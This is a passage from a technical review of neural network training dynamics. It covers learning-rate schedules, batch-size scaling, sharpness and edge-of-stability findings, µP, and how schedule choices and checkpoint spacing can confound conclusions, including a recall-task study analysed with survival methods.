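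Dang and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences between directions in weight space. If an optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient, every step has length η. In a direction where the gradient is a tenth the size of the noise, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, and the average progress per step is 0.08η. Quadrupling the batch size doubles this to 0.16η, in line with the square-root rule. In a direction where the gradient is three times the size of the noise, the sign is almost always right already. A larger batch adds almost nothing to the progress per step, so η has to grow in proportion to the batch size to make up for the smaller number of steps. A network has directions of both kinds, so no single learning rate suits them all.

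For most of one language-model run, much of the increase in loss from switching to a larger batch size and learning rate came from a tiny share of directions. Researchers continued the run at 16 times the batch size and four times the learning rate, which raised the loss. They then kept the original small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of roughly 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the increase for branches that started between steps 1,000 and 9,000, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the increase by at most 3%. Keeping the small-batch updates in the sharpest directions no longer helped in branches that started near the end of training, when the learning rate was decaying.

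### Why the loss drops when the learning rate decays

Jitter helps to explain the odd loss curve of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. During the constant stretch, the loss is usually higher than with a cosine schedule. It drops sharply during the decay and often ends up lower than with cosine.

Wen and colleagues explain this by describing the loss landscape as a river valley, with steep sides and a river along the floor that slopes gently downhill. Progress along the river depends on the learning rate summed over training steps, while the extra loss from bouncing between the sides depends on the current learning rate. A high learning rate therefore makes fast progress along the river, but the extra loss from bouncing hides that progress until the learning rate decays.

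The loss ½x² − 0.02y is a simple valley of this kind, with its river along x = 0. Suppose the noise acts only on x, with variance 1. One run uses a learning rate of 0.1 for 500 steps and then 0.01 for 200 steps, while the other uses 0.01 throughout:

| | Loss along the river | Loss from jitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then low: step 500 | −0.0200 | 0.0263 | 0.0063 |
| Low throughout: step 500 | −0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
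| High, then low: step 700 | −0.0208 | 0.0029 | −0.0179 |
| Low throughout: step 700 | −0.0028 | 0.0025 | −0.0003 |

At step 500, the first run has a higher loss even though it has travelled ten times as far along the river. Almost all of its later drop in loss comes from reduced jitter.

Wen and colleagues looked for such a valley in a real model by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and measuring the loss on the straight line between two checkpoints. When the learning rate had been constant between the checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. When the learning rate had decayed, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

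They suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable words are. In a toy language where each city has its own mix of residents' names, they prove that the curvature for a city equals 1 − Σp², where each p is the frequency of a name. The curvature is zero if all residents share one name and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two. Predictable facts therefore form the flat river, and uncertain choices form the steep sides.

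That explanation is incomplete, because Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same shapes in a small image classifier as in a 160-million-parameter language model. They also discuss a rival explanation, that the theory of convex (bowl-shaped) losses predicts the same curve without any special valley. According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), a schedule-dependent bound from this theory predicts the precise shape of the loss curve. The two explanations are compatible, since the toy valley above is convex. But the sharp drop at the end of a run isn't evidence that the real loss has a winding river.

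Other recent work asks when the decay should begin. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, start from a formula for the final loss that holds up to constant factors:

final loss ≈ A(T) + Σⱼ K(T − tⱼ) ηⱼ²

Here tⱼ is the summed learning rate up to step j, and T is the total for the whole run. A(T) is the error that remains because the network has not finished learning, and it shrinks as T^(−s), with a smaller s for harder tasks. Step j adds noise in proportion to ηⱼ², and K describes how much of that noise remains at the end of the run. K falls roughly as (T − tⱼ)^(−(2 − 1/q)), where q describes how quickly the features of the data decline in importance.

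The best schedule depends on whether s is above or below 1 − 1/q. For easier tasks, the learning rate should fall from the start. For harder ones, it should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and fall only near the end, because the network needs a large T. If q is 2, the boundary is s = 0.5, and the learning rate should fall in proportion to the cube of the time left in the decay. The proofs cover kernel regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. In Li and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, a later decay also worked better for harder tasks.

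If learning-rate decay mostly removes jitter, it shouldn't change the ranking of runs that start the decay at the same learning rate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports that runs of a 100-million-parameter model with the same peak learning rate but different warmup lengths mostly kept their order after the decay. Where the order changed, runs with a longer warmup moved ahead.

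Raising the learning rate again should also do no lasting harm. Wen and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, let the learning rate decay to produce a usable model, and then returned it directly to its high value. The results were about as good as those of separate cosine runs tuned for each length of training. Earlier researchers had found that raising the learning rate after a full cosine schedule hurts performance, which is then slow to recover. Wen and colleagues suspect that the long period at a low learning rate damages the model, which would mean that a low learning rate does more than change the jitter.

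### When the path changes

Belloni and colleagues found direct signs of such a change. As the learning rate decayed, sharpness rose in both of their models, and the weights began to move in directions of higher curvature. This fits the full-batch experiment, in which a high learning rate kept the weights out of sharper regions and lowering it let the sharpness rise to the new limit.

It was unclear whether a similar limit applies to language models. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, using models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and added just enough curvature to cancel any downward curvature. They then simulated further training at various learning rates. In one example, the simulation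 stayed bounded at the real learning rate but diverged at a rate 20% higher. At many checkpoints, the real learning rate was similarly close to the limit.

After the learning rate dropped, the runs were below the limit. In some, the limit then fell back towards the new learning rate, as expected if the loss was sharpening again. After larger drops, the limit stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of the run. Runs with small batches also stayed below the limit, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano's image classifiers reached their limit at every batch size. Cai and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and other settings along with the batch size, so batch size may not be the only cause of the difference.

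A learning rate's effect on the trajectory can persist after the learning rate is changed. From the same start, the two-weight network ends at one point under gradient flow and at another with a learning rate of 0.4. Lowering the learning rate afterwards does not remove this difference, because the gradient is zero at both points. Comparing the runs at equal summed learning rates does not remove it either.

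Wiemann and Melchior (2025), in *Optimization as a Dynamical System*, trained a model to choose learning rates using records of earlier runs. The model tended to raise the learning rate above the stability limit for a while. The resulting networks ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape and scored better on test data than networks trained with standard schedules. This doesn't show that flatness caused the better scores, because the schedules also differed in other ways.

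The timing of weight decay can also matter. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto applied weight decay to image classifiers for only part of training. Networks that had it only during an early period generalised about as well as those that had it throughout, while introducing it after that period gave almost no benefit. Weight decay seems to work in these networks by changing the early path. If it worked by favouring small final weights, as is often said, the late phase would be the important one. The result may not extend to language models, which usually see each text only once.

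### Starting weights and changing features

The size of the starting weights can determine whether a network's internal features change at all. In the two-weight network, w₁ plays the part of the features and w₂ reads them out. Under gradient flow, w₁² − w₂² stays constant, so the end of each run follows from its start:

| Start | End | Growth of w₁ | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10.0005, 0.1) | 0.005% | 100 |
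| (2, 0) | (2.06, 0.49) | 3% | 4.5 |
| (0.1, 0) | (1.0025, 0.9975) | tenfold | 2 |

All three networks start with an output of zero and learn the same function. With the largest initialization, w₁ hardly changes, and training w₂ alone would give almost the same result. With the smallest initialization, both weights have to grow.

Theorists distinguish between lazy and rich training. In lazy training, the weights of a large network change so little that its features stay as they were at the start, and the output depends almost linearly on the weights. In rich training, the features develop. Internal structures can therefore form, compete and disappear only in rich training. A study of a lazily trained network would find no such history because of the scale of the network's weights, not because of the task.

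### Comparing networks of different widths

Widening a network can have a similar effect unless the experimenter adjusts the other settings. Take a layer in which each neuron adds up n inputs of size about 1. Random starting weights of size about 1/√n give a sum of about 1, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. An Adam step changes each weight by about the learning rate, η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it can change by about ηn. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 for 256 inputs and 4.1 for 4,096, so a learning rate that is moderate in the narrow network is far too high in the wide one.

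Making the learning rate η proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, keeps the change in this layer's features the same at every width. If η shrinks faster, the features change less and less as the network gets wider. Maximal update parameterisation (µP) uses powers of n chosen in this way to scale the learning rates and starting weights of every kind of layer. According to Simon and colleagues, if training neither stalls nor explodes as the width grows without limit, the features either stay frozen or keep changing, as they do under µP.

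Simon and colleagues show that in transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual settings, but stayed nearly constant under µP. So when researchers compare networks of different widths at one learning rate without µP, some will be better tuned than others.

The theory covers only infinitely wide networks, so it does not predict how wide a network must be before its best hyperparameters stop changing, and µP's usefulness depends on that width. The theory also leaves out the usual case in which the number of training examples far exceeds the network's width. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few summary statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best hyperparameters, which may be why µP works at ordinary sizes. Researchers have extended the approach to depth, but not yet to other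 dimensions of scale.

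## Separating the dynamics from hyperparameter effects

Researchers often compare two network designs by training both for the same number of steps and counting how often each succeeds. If the learning-rate schedule suits one design better, some of the difference in success is due to the schedule rather than the design. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) examines such a case and shows how much of an apparent improvement the schedule can explain.

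### A recall test and its schedule

The network had 78,000 parameters and was recurrent, so it read a sequence one token at a time and carried a memory forward. Each sequence contained key-value pairs scattered among noise tokens. When a key appeared as a query, the network had to give the matching value.

The network stored each pair by adding the product of a key vector and a value vector to a memory matrix, and recalled a value by multiplying that matrix by a query vector. Tambde had proposed orthogonalising the matrix at every read. This makes its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, roughly equal, so a few strong patterns no longer dominate the rest. When Aquino-Michaels repeated the comparison, 9 of 16 seeds learned the task with the orthogonalised read and 3 of 16 without it.

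Those runs used a cosine schedule that ended at step 2,000. Aquino-Michaels then stretched the schedule to 4,000 steps and left the ordinary network unchanged. By step 2,000, 11 of the same 16 seeds had learned the task:

| Schedule | Counted at step | Ordinary read | Orthogonalised read |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine ending at step 2,000 | 2,000 | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| cosine ending at step 4,000 | 2,000 | 11 of 16 | – |
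| cosine ending at step 4,000 | 4,000 | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| constant learning rate | 2,000 | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

Every run sat on a plateau at about 3% accuracy. The successful ones then escaped, rising quickly to 90% or more. On the longer schedule, the ordinary network's median escape was at step 1,600. At that step, a cosine schedule that decays to zero is at 65% of its peak if it ends at step 4,000, but at 10% if it ends at step 2,000. The original schedule had therefore nearly stopped training by the time many of these runs would have escaped.

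### Success rates as cut-off measurements

A success count at step 2,000 shows how many runs escaped before that step, but it doesn't distinguish a run that would have escaped at step 2,100 from one that would never have escaped. Statisticians call such a measurement censored.

Suppose that an ordinary network has a 5% chance of escaping in every 100 steps and an altered one has a 10% chance. The altered network's advantage never changes, but the gap between the success rates depends on when the experimenter stops:

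| Steps allowed | Ordinary network | Altered network | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23% | 41% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 64% | 88% | 24 |
| 6,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | 4 |

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, works with the escape times instead. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs that have not yet escaped as

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all escape times up to t

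where dᵢ is the number of runs that escape at that time and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it. Take ten runs, of which two escape at step 1,000. The experimenter stops three others at step 1,500, and one more run escapes at step 2,000. The estimate is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.64, so 36% have escaped by step 2,000. Counting the stopped runs as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 43%.

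Researchers can also use the method to compare hazards. A run's hazard is its chance of escaping in the next short interval, given that it has not escaped yet. In a grid of 144 runs at constant learning rates, Aquino-Michaels estimated that the orthogonalised read multiplied the hazard by 6.4 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.7).

Survival analysis corrects for the cut-off, but it can't show what would have happened under another schedule, because a decaying learning rate lowers the hazard itself. An earlier analysis of the cosine runs suggested that the orthogonalised read helped more on harder versions of the task. This pattern disappeared at constant learning rates, although the intervals were wide enough to allow a threefold change in either direction.

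The estimate also assumes that censoring is unrelated to escape. Some runs at high learning rates became unstable and collapsed, and Aquino-Michaels counted them as censored at that point. If those runs were unusually likely or unlikely to escape, the estimated hazards are biased.

### What the altered read contributed

The orthogonalised read still had an advantage when the schedule was matched. On the 4,000-step schedule, all 16 seeds succeeded with it, and their median escape came at step 1,200 instead of 1,600. But each step took about six times as long. With equal computing time and a constant learning rate, 14 of 16 ordinary networks succeeded, compared with 13 of 16 using the orthogonalised read. On the hardest version of the task, the orthogonalised read did clearly better after equal numbers of steps, but nobody has run the comparison at equal computing time.

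The orthogonalised read helped the network learn the task more than it helped the finished network perform it. Adding it after training rescued none of the 12 failed networks that were at chance. When Aquino-Michaels removed it from nine successful networks, seven still solved the task, with a modest loss of accuracy. In another experiment, Aquino-Michaels started training with the orthogonalised read and gradually withdrew it after each escape. Thirteen of 16 runs succeeded and ended as ordinary networks with an average accuracy of 99.6%. The design of these finished networks does not show that their training depended on a different way of reading the memory.

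The failed networks had stored more information than they used in their answers. Aquino-Michaels fitted a linear decoder to the memory matrix and tested it on new sequences. Given the network's own stored key, the decoder recovered the right value 52% of the time from ordinary networks that had failed, most of which answered about 3% of queries correctly. Given a wrong key, it was right about 5% of the time. So these networks had mainly failed to learn how to read their memory. Their storage was also incomplete, since the decoder reached 88% on ordinary networks that had succeeded. Testing the decoder on untrained networks would be another useful control, because even random weights can store recoverable information.

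These results come from one small architecture and one family of artificial tasks, with 4 to 16 seeds per setting. Aquino-Michaels treats only two comparisons as confirmatory, the original one between the two reads and the one between the two schedules. The others are exploratory. The study is good evidence that a schedule can produce most of an apparent architectural gain, but it is unknown how often this happens in larger networks.

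### Causes that change together

The same difficulty arises within a single run. Most schedules change the learning rate at every step, so a difference between an early and a late checkpoint could come from the stage of training or from the learning rate. Liu and colleagues' measurements of sensitivity to tiny changes are an example. With each of three seeds, the sensitive checkpoint came between steps 1,500 and 3,500 and the stable one between steps 4,000 and 5,000, when the learning rate was lower. Because the steps varied between seeds, they argue that the contrast does not follow a fixed schedule. When they repeated the experiment at 0.8 times the usual learning rate, the updates of disturbed and undisturbed runs still differed much more at a sensitive checkpoint (78%) than at a stable one (16%). This rules out a dependence on the exact learning rate, but multiplying a whole schedule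 by 0.8 leaves the ratio between its early and late values unchanged. Separating the two causes would require continuing both checkpoints at both learning rates to see whether the sensitivity depends on the checkpoint or the rate.

The learning rate can also confound the relationship between sharpness and generalisation. Many researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better. In full-batch training, however, sharpness settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so runs with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 end up near 200 and 100. If the higher rate improves test accuracy for a reason unrelated to sharpness, the flatter networks will still be the more accurate ones. Across several kinds of model, Andriushchenko and co-authors found in 2023 that sharpness correlated more strongly with settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. They also found that a higher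 learning rate went with better generalisation in some set-ups and worse in others.

Using identical settings for both networks can still favour one of them. In the recall task with a medium-sized vocabulary and a learning rate of 0.001, six of eight runs succeeded with the orthogonalised read and none succeeded without it. At 0.003, over three vocabulary sizes, 24 of 24 runs succeeded with it and 14 of 24 without it. The ordinary network's failures at 0.001 were therefore mainly due to the low learning rate, not an inability to learn the task. Batch size also mattered. Tambde's main result, on the largest vocabulary, used batches of 64 sequences. With batches of 16 and the same schedule, every version of the network stayed at chance. With 64, one of eight ordinary networks succeeded, compared with five of eight using the orthogonalised read.

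### Results that depend on the measurement

Another weakness of sharpness is that it can change while the network's function stays the same. In the two-weight network, for example, it is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The same can happen in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Dinh and co-authors used this in 2017 to show that a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without altering any predictions. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises.

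Sharpness still matters for training. The two-weight network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but at a learning rate of 0.4 it is stable only at the first point. At the second, a small error along the sharpest direction grows about 39-fold in one step. Rescaling undermines claims that connect sharpness to generalisation, but the stability limit still applies.

The interval between checkpoints also affects what researchers see. Suppose a weight drifts upwards by 0.001 per step while alternating between 0.1 above and 0.1 below that trend. It appears to jump back and forth by about 0.2 if researchers save it at every step, but to rise smoothly by 0.002 at a time if they save it at every second step. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would also hide the oscillation.

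Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, measured how much such choices matter. The method collects the weight changes between successive checkpoints and extracts modes, directions in which many weights move together in fixed proportions. It then ranks the modes by their effect on the network's output. For a small transformer that learned to continue repeated patterns, Honarvar analysed the same five runs at four spacings:

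| Steps between checkpoints | Modes needed for 90% of the measured effect | Overlap of the top five modes with those at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | – |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 1 would mean that the two sets of modes span the same directions. A few modes were enough at every spacing, which makes that finding fairly robust, but the modes themselves changed with the spacing. In the public language model Pythia-70M, increasing the number of checkpoints from 51 to 101 raised the number of modes needed from 13 to 21. The count had not stabilized, so it reflects the choice of checkpoints as much as the training run.

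### Experiments that separate the causes

The most direct way to separate the dynamics from hyperparameter effects is to fork a run, so that the continuations start from the same weights and optimiser state and receive the same batches. In Liu and colleagues' small model, a tiny change to the weights made the updates differ by about 50% on average after 200 steps, while a different batch order made them differ by about 143%. The effect of batch order would easily have hidden the effect of the weight change. A fork shows what a change did from that checkpoint in that run, and other seeds or stages of training may respond differently.

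To test whether an effect holds across seeds, each seed can be run under every schedule, so that the runs being compared share the same random choices. In the recall study, eight seeds failed on the short schedule but succeeded on the long one, and none did the reverse. If the schedule made no difference, the probability of all eight changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

Crossing more settings can reveal how they combine. Aquino-Michaels trained 120 ordinary networks at five batch sizes and three learning rates, and fitted a formula for the hazard in which η is the learning rate and B the batch size:

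hazard ∝ η^3.0 × (η²/B)^(−1.65)

The second factor represents gradient noise. Doubling the batch size alone triples the hazard, which fits the sensitivity to batch size. Doubling the learning rate alone lowers the hazard by about 16%, because the extra noise outweighs the benefit of the larger steps. But a power law can only rise or only fall as the learning rate increases, so it can't by itself produce the peak at an intermediate learning rate that Aquino-Michaels saw in the 144-run grid.

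Branching and crossing don't show which internal change was responsible, so researchers have to intervene on the suspected cause, as they did with BERT's grammatical attention heads. In the recall study, one suspected cause was a drop in the memory matrix's effective rank (roughly, the number of patterns it holds at comparable strength) from about 11 to 2.5 within 200 steps. A different rule for writing to the matrix kept the rank near 10, but only 2 of 16 seeds succeeded, so preserving the rank was not enough to produce an escape.

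Interventions need controls, because almost any interference can slow training. Honarvar restarted a run from the same initial weights and removed the part of every gradient along the run's leading mode. Accuracy on unseen examples at step 7,000 averaged 30%, compared with 96% in undisturbed runs. Accuracy was 89% when Honarvar instead blocked a mode with a similar amount of movement but less effect on the output. It was 96% when he blocked a version of the leading mode with the weights shuffled within each part of the network. These controls show that the particular combination of weights mattered. Honarvar could identify the leading mode only from a completed run, though, and training stopped at step 10,000, so blocking may have delayed learning rather than prevented it. The recall study has the same cut-off problem.

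### Comparing runs at the same point

Researchers can compare runs that progress at different speeds at the same summed learning rate instead of the same step. By step 2,000, the ordinary recall network's summed learning rate was about 1,000 times the peak rate on the short schedule, 1,640 times on the long one and 2,000 times at a constant rate. The numbers of successes were 3, 11 and 8. A larger sum did not always bring more successes, though with 16 seeds the difference between 11 and 8 could be chance. The larger grid gives clearer evidence, because some runs at a low learning rate escaped after a smaller sum than runs at a higher rate needed. If matching the summed learning rate removes a difference, the difference was probably one of speed, but a difference that remains could come from noise or a change of path.

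Another option is to compare runs at equal loss. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) did this for several optimisers. It measured sign agreement, the share of weights whose movement over the next five checkpoints has the same sign as their latest movement. Random movement would give about 50%. Over the range of loss that all the optimisers passed through, agreement was close to 50% with Muon and between 58% and 73% with SAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions. The difference therefore can't come only from how far each optimiser had lowered the loss. But a run at a high learning rate can have travelled further along a valley than a low-rate run with the same loss, because jitter raises the high-rate run's loss.

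A stricter test is to predict the outcome of runs before they happen, as Wortsman and colleagues did when they forecast that a larger model would diverge. Aquino-Michaels found that during the plateau, gradients from separate batches agreed more in the runs that later escaped. But attempts to predict which seeds would succeed from early measurements failed on new runs. Many measurements differ between successful and failed runs in hindsight, but only some of them are useful in advance.

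Honarvar took a partial step in this direction by fixing every setting of the Pythia analysis before looking at the test texts. Twenty modes then accounted for 97% of the variation in how the model's logits had changed during training, but the reconstructed model never chose the same top token as the real one. Because the settings were fixed first, Honarvar could not choose them to favour the result. However, Honarvar tested the new texts on the same training run, and the result depended heavily on the choice of score.

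### Patterns that survive a change of settings

A pattern that appears under many settings is less likely to be a side effect of one of them. Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns in three Pythia language models and 30 image classifiers, which covered five architectures, each trained under six configurations. The classifiers were trained for 50 passes through their data, while the Pythia models were trained for closer to one.

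In 29 of 32 comparisons, biases and normalisation weights had higher sign agreement than the large weight matrices. They also scored higher on a second measure of predictability in all 32. In Pythia, the difference could come from weight decay, which applied only to the matrices. But five of the six classifier configurations used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

Other patterns depended on how the weights were grouped. When Wang and colleagues divided each network into blocks of 16 neighbouring weights, a convolutional network appeared more predictable than a vision transformer of similar size. Measures that did not use blocks ranked the transformer higher. In the convolutional network, a block roughly matched one small image filter, whose weights tend to move together. Shuffling the weights between blocks lowered the convolutional network's score by 66–87%.

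One apparent event in the training of Pythia-70M came from the baseline used for comparison. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of unusually predictable groups in the attention layers fell from 51 to 3, although the predictability of the groups themselves barely changed. Wang and colleagues had defined "unusual" by comparison with randomly reshuffled groups, and the reshuffled groups had suddenly become more predictable. They traced this increase to about 1% of the weights, which were moving strongly and together across many attention heads. The drop in the count therefore reflected a real change in the network, but not a loss of predictable structure.

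The rise in sign agreement also doesn't depend on the loss starting to increase. In the two smaller Pythia models, sign agreement rose as the loss reached its lowest point and began to increase. In the larger, 410-million-parameter model, sign agreement rose while the loss was still falling.

Wang and colleagues also trained 12 networks for a blind audit, in which the analysts weren't told the training settings. Blinding guards against analysts seeing the patterns they expect, but the paper lists the audit without reporting results, so the audit can't yet count as support.

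Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, report that the relative sizes of each weight matrix's singular values settled early in training, while the weights themselves were still far from their final values. They measured relative size by dividing each singular value by the sum of all the singular values in its matrix. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, and it survived changes to the schedule, the weight decay and the optimiser. In the smallest model, the relative sizes settled around step 1,000, as the loss went from a fast fall to a slow one.

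The timing was consistent across settings, but the size of the remaining changes was not. After the proportions had settled, they varied about ten times less with Muon than with Adam. They also varied less as soon as the learning rate was cut, and more with weight decay than without it. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the variation per step that is proportional to η/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the size of the weight matrix. The matrix's size likely matters because an update of size 0.1 changes a matrix of size 10 by 1%, but a matrix of size 100 by only 0.1%. Growing weights would therefore make the proportions vary less even if the updates stayed the same size.

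Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that this stability slows the fall in the loss. They prove an upper limit on how fast the loss can fall for a one-layer transformer trained by full-batch gradient descent, with weights that grow at every step. This is weaker than showing that the stability causes the slowdown. In their experiments, cutting the learning rate reduced the variation and lowered the loss, while weight decay increased the variation and still gave a lower final loss. They conclude that less variation doesn't imply better performance. The amount of variation depends strongly on the hyperparameters, so it is a poor measure of a model's progress unless those are known.

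### When a hyperparameter is part of the mechanism

A hyperparameter can affect an outcome only by changing the steps of training, so explaining the outcome by the hyperparameter is compatible with explaining it by the dynamics. In the recall study, the long schedule improved results by keeping the learning rate high during the period in which runs could leave the plateau, which gave them time to do so.

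Controlling for a hyperparameter can hide the effect that researchers want to measure. Suppose a high learning rate improves generalisation by keeping sharpness low. In full-batch training at a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness of every run stays close to 2/η, so it barely varies between runs. An experimenter comparing these runs will find no relationship between sharpness and test accuracy, even though sharpness is the mechanism in this example. A better test would keep the learning rate fixed and change the sharpness in another way, for example by adding a sharpness penalty to the loss.

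Weight decay pulls weights steadily towards zero, which makes their movement more predictable. When Wang and colleagues increased it in a vision transformer, sign agreement rose to nearly 90%. Comparing only runs with equal weight decay would remove this effect, even though it is a change in the dynamics. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 70.7% between the two highest settings, so more predictable movement did not mean better training.

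Whether to hold a setting fixed depends on the question. An experimenter testing whether the orthogonalised read improves learning should give both networks the same schedule, or tune each one equally well. Explaining why the longer schedule helps requires varying the schedule and measuring what changes inside the run. Aquino-Michaels did part of this by measuring the agreement between gradients from separate batches at a constant learning rate. At step 600, it averaged 0.45 in ordinary runs that later escaped and 0.20 in those that did not. The orthogonalised read also raised the agreement, to 0.42 on average during the plateau, so the schedule and the read may help through the same internal change. But no experiment has changed the agreement directly, and raising the learning rate fourfold for the weights that control reading gave only 4 successes out of 16, so stronger training of those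 weights was not enough.

### Cost and access to training runs

These designs multiply the number of runs. Combining two architectures, two schedules and 16 seeds takes 64 runs. The recall study could afford hundreds because its networks were tiny, and the computing cost about $120 in total. Nobody trains a 375-billion-parameter model 64 times. Developers can still train short branches from a few of its checkpoints, but these can't show effects that take most of a run to build up.

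Storage is another limit, because branching from the exact state of a run requires saving the optimiser state as well as the weights. The 154 released weights-only checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model take up 436 gigabytes. For the 7-billion-parameter model whose weights and optimiser state came to 95 gigabytes, 154 full checkpoints would take up almost 15 terabytes.

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that outsiders rarely see intermediate checkpoints and even more rarely see repeated runs, a complaint that applies to almost every design described here. She added that much research ignores random variation between runs. The 50 PolyPythias runs help with this, but they only cover models up to 410 million parameters.

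Public checkpoints can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues found that the file for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model appears to come from a different run. The checkpoints on either side are nearly identical to each other, so an analysis that missed the error would seem to show the network suddenly changing and then changing back. The researchers excluded the affected measurements and left this model out of their comparisons between model sizes.

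Even a complete set of released checkpoints only lets outside researchers study training under the hyperparameters the developers chose. The Pythia models share their data and number of steps, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model's peak learning rate was a fifth of the smallest models'. Wang and colleagues found that small groups of predictable weights appeared much later in the larger model's attention layers than in those of the 70-million-parameter model, where they were present by step 20,000. Size could be the reason, but the larger model's learning rates also added up to far less by any given step. The released runs can't separate the two explanations, so someone would have to retrain the smaller model at the lower rate.
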